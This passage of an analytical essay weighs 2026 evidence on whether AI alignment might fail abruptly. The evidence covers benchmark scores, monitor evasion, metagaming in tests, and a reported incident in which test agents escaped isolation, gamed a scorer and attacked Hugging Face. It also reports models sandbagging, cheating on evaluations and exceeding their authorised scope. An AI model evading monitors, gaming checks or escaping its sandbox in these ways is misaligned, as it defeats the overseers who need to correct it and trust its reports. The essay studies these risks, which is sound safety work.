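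A score can also jump because a task has many steps, even if the model's reliability at each step improves only modestly. Suppose winning a game takes 20 correct inferences in a row. A model that gets each one right 80% of the time will win about 1% of its games. At 90% it will win 12%, at 95% 36%, and at 98% 67%. ARC Prize observed a similar pattern, in which leading models generally play about as efficiently as humans once they understand how a game works.

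Scores also depend on memory. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. With a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, Astra scored up to 99.9%, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

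Some of the low scores therefore reflected forgetting, not an inability to work out the rules. The comparison between 0.50% and 62.7% excludes the special harness, but good notes still raise a model's score, and ARC Prize singled out Astra's for their precision. Better note-taking is a gain in ability, though a narrower one than a leap in general intelligence. On another broad index, from Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored 6 points above Sol and only tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

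### Cyber ability above its trend

Stronger evidence of abrupt growth comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need for them. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which means an almost sixfold increase each year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

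This ability matters more to the argument for catastrophe than skill at unfamiliar games, since an AI that wanted to escape human correction would probably have to break into computers. But AISI doesn't know whether the two models are a one-off departure from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one. It also can't tell how much further Mythos Preview's ability extends, because only six of its test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time.

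The finding favours the strong reading's claim about speed in one important domain. The strong reading also requires alignment to fail at the same time, and the finding gives no evidence about whether it does.

### What a smooth index could hide

Steady growth on a broad index doesn't rule out a threshold. Epoch plots finished models by release date, so a jump in the middle of a training run might appear only as a slightly better model. A single model can also change a lot between versions. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

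Combining many tests into one score also dilutes a change in any one ability. Suppose a model gained the one skill it needed to carry out plans lasting several weeks. If few of the tests involved such plans, its overall score would barely rise, even though it could now do things that no earlier model could.

Benchmarks may also fail to test the ability that matters. Astra invented its own notation for the ARC-AGI-3 games and revised its ideas as it played, which looks like a small version of the open-ended learning that Byrnes describes. But ARC Prize points out that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a model has the discernment Byrnes thinks such learning needs.

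Capability trends also cannot rule out the point of no return that the intermediate reading depends on, since an AI could reach it while capabilities are improving steadily. Whether that leads to catastrophe depends on whether people have found the important failures by then.

### Models that think about the test

Tests of alignment are useful only if a model behaves similarly when nobody is testing it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI alignment research blog, 2026), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stretch of training that aimed only to improve its capabilities. The share of cases in alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never wrote this in capability tests.

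OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests during this period. The researchers use "metagaming" for the broader habit of thinking about how someone might grade or monitor the model. This habit grew in both kinds of test, and in one test it grew even though the model's reasoning did not get longer. The researchers suspect that metagaming helps a model earn reward in many kinds of training. If so, it is a real example of what Soares's attractor well predicts.

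The study also comes close to the experiment needed to test the strong reading, because it followed a single system as its abilities grew. It found no sudden collapse in alignment. In one test, the model could give a safety board a false copy of answers it had submitted privately. Its rate of misaligned actions went up and down but ended near where it had started. But that rate was high throughout, and OpenAI had not yet given the model any alignment training, so the model had little alignment to lose.

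Between this stage and o3's release, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test that tempted the model to falsify records. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In a test of deliberate underperformance, however, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Uneven results like these fit the weak reading. The growth of metagaming also gives some support to the intermediate reading, because good test results become less informative if models behave well mainly when they expect someone to check.

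### Reasoning that is harder to read

Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought for bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this works less well for Astra than for Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text.

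These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone tells it to evade monitoring, not what it tends to do. But they affect how far we can trust OpenAI's other results. If monitors flag half as many serious problems, the model may be misbehaving half as often, or the monitors may be catching half as large a share of the misbehaviour. Better behaviour is probably the better explanation for Astra, because harmful actions leave traces outside the chain of thought. As reasoning becomes harder to read, though, a low number of flags will be less reassuring.

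The design of future models could make this worse. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, a network that can pass its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Commercial choices would then prevent people from seeing how models reason, without any leap in capability, much as the intermediate reading allows.

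A model can leave little evidence for its monitors even when it isn't trying to evade them. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations attempted to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked and often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they communicated through an unauthorized message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, the agents developed a general method of cheating on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it.

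The attack was fast, but CyberScoop (2026) reports that the behaviour behind it had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. The company had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which the programmer Simon Willison based on an OpenAI presentation, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked to cancel some credentials and found that they were already invalid.

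OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails the company uses for its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. OpenAI wasn't using those guardrails where the problem arose. This fits Krakovna's observation that people might miss even a slow dangerous change because they aren't paying attention.

There is little outside evidence on the earlier months. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Fortune (2026), summarizing the two reports, says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from July 7 to 13. The account of what went wrong before then is therefore OpenAI's own, though a company has little reason to invent warning signs it ignored.

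Another failure also took about two months to surface. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and the company didn't learn of it until August. Between February and June 2026, a new model took first place on Epoch's index about every six weeks. At that pace, a fault that takes two months to discover could easily have carried over into a more capable model by then.

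Both incidents support the intermediate reading's claim that people may fail to use the time a gradual change gives them. They don't support the claim that the failure is permanent, because OpenAI could still investigate and change its systems afterwards. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

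### Pauses, a shelved model and attempts at repair

Besides promising to do better, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as Axios reported that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

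At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI caught the fault before release and acted on it, which is good evidence against the prediction that developers will ignore warnings. But the decision was voluntary, and a competitor in the same position might choose differently.

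The shelved model also followed Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model. Astra's improvements apparently didn't fully carry over, which fits the weak reading, although the two models' training may have differed in ways that explain the change.

OpenAI's attempt to fix the fault behind the Hugging Face breach shows how hard it is to know whether a fix has worked. OpenAI built a new evaluation that tests whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that Sol, without the safeguards used in public products, did this 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But in AISI's supply-chain tests, Astra attempted attacks outside its permitted scope in 29% of runs.

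A model can therefore get a perfect score on a test based on a known failure and still fail in a closely related situation. Tests for other kinds of misconduct might not reveal the problem either. In July, Apollo Research assessed Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, and found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. That may well be true even though Sol leaves its permitted scope in almost half of OpenAI's hardest tasks, because scheming and overstepping are different faults.

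The most encouraging result on repair comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do research, had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This result is some evidence that AI can do useful parts of alignment research, though Byrnes doubts that it can take over the work before it becomes dangerous.

Ten cases are too few to establish a high repair rate. If the true rate were 75% and the cases were independent, all ten repairs would succeed about one time in 18. The study also started from failures that people had already picked out, whereas the incidents at OpenAI continued because nobody had noticed or acted on them. If developers find 60% of serious failures and repair 95% of those, they repair 57% overall. Perfect automated repair would raise this only to 60%, so better detection would help much more.

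### Observations that would separate the readings

Most of this evidence fits more than one reading, partly because the researchers who collected it were studying other questions. A better experiment would test one model at many points in its training, with alignment training already under way. At each point, researchers would measure its skill and its alignment on the same unfamiliar tasks, including long ones where breaking a rule would help.

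Developers could measure detection with blind audits, in which one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. These audits would show how many flaws the auditors missed, which an ordinary record of repairs does not. Repeating them with each new generation of models would show whether detection was keeping up. Concern about this led to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study based partly on interviews with 25 experts.

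| Observation | Strong reading predicts | Intermediate reading predicts | Weak reading predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment of one model during training** | It holds, then collapses within a short period | It fails at some stage, perhaps slowly, and the same methods no longer restore it | It trails skill, but more training can narrow the gap |
| **Share of planted flaws that auditors find** | Possibly steady until the threshold, then very low | Falls as models improve, unless auditors find better methods | No particular trend |
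| **A system that keeps learning by itself** | It resists correction soon after reaching the threshold | It moves beyond its developers' control, possibly over years | It needs frequent correction but may keep accepting it |

If alignment holds up to Astra's level, that would be weaker evidence against the strong reading than a collapse would be for it, because the threshold could still lie higher and Soares hasn't said where he expects it. His prediction would be much easier to test if he or a defender named a level in advance, such as the ability to complete a month of original research without help. If several systems then passed that level and still accepted shutdown when they had no reason to think they were being tested, that would be strong evidence against his prediction.

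Byrnes's definition of the turn is more useful here because researchers could recognize a system that keeps improving just by running longer. They could let an early, fairly weak system of this kind learn for a while, test whether it still accepted correction, and then let it continue. The intermediate reading would become more plausible if the system repeatedly developed new aims that retraining couldn't remove, and less plausible if retraining kept working as the system moved into subjects its developers hadn't foreseen.

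Nobody can safely test whether a loss of control is permanent, but people can watch for the conditions that would make it permanent. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. It would then be informative for outside testers to give the resulting model scenarios that OpenAI hasn't seen, and to publish how often the model leaves its permitted scope and how long OpenAI's monitors take to notice.
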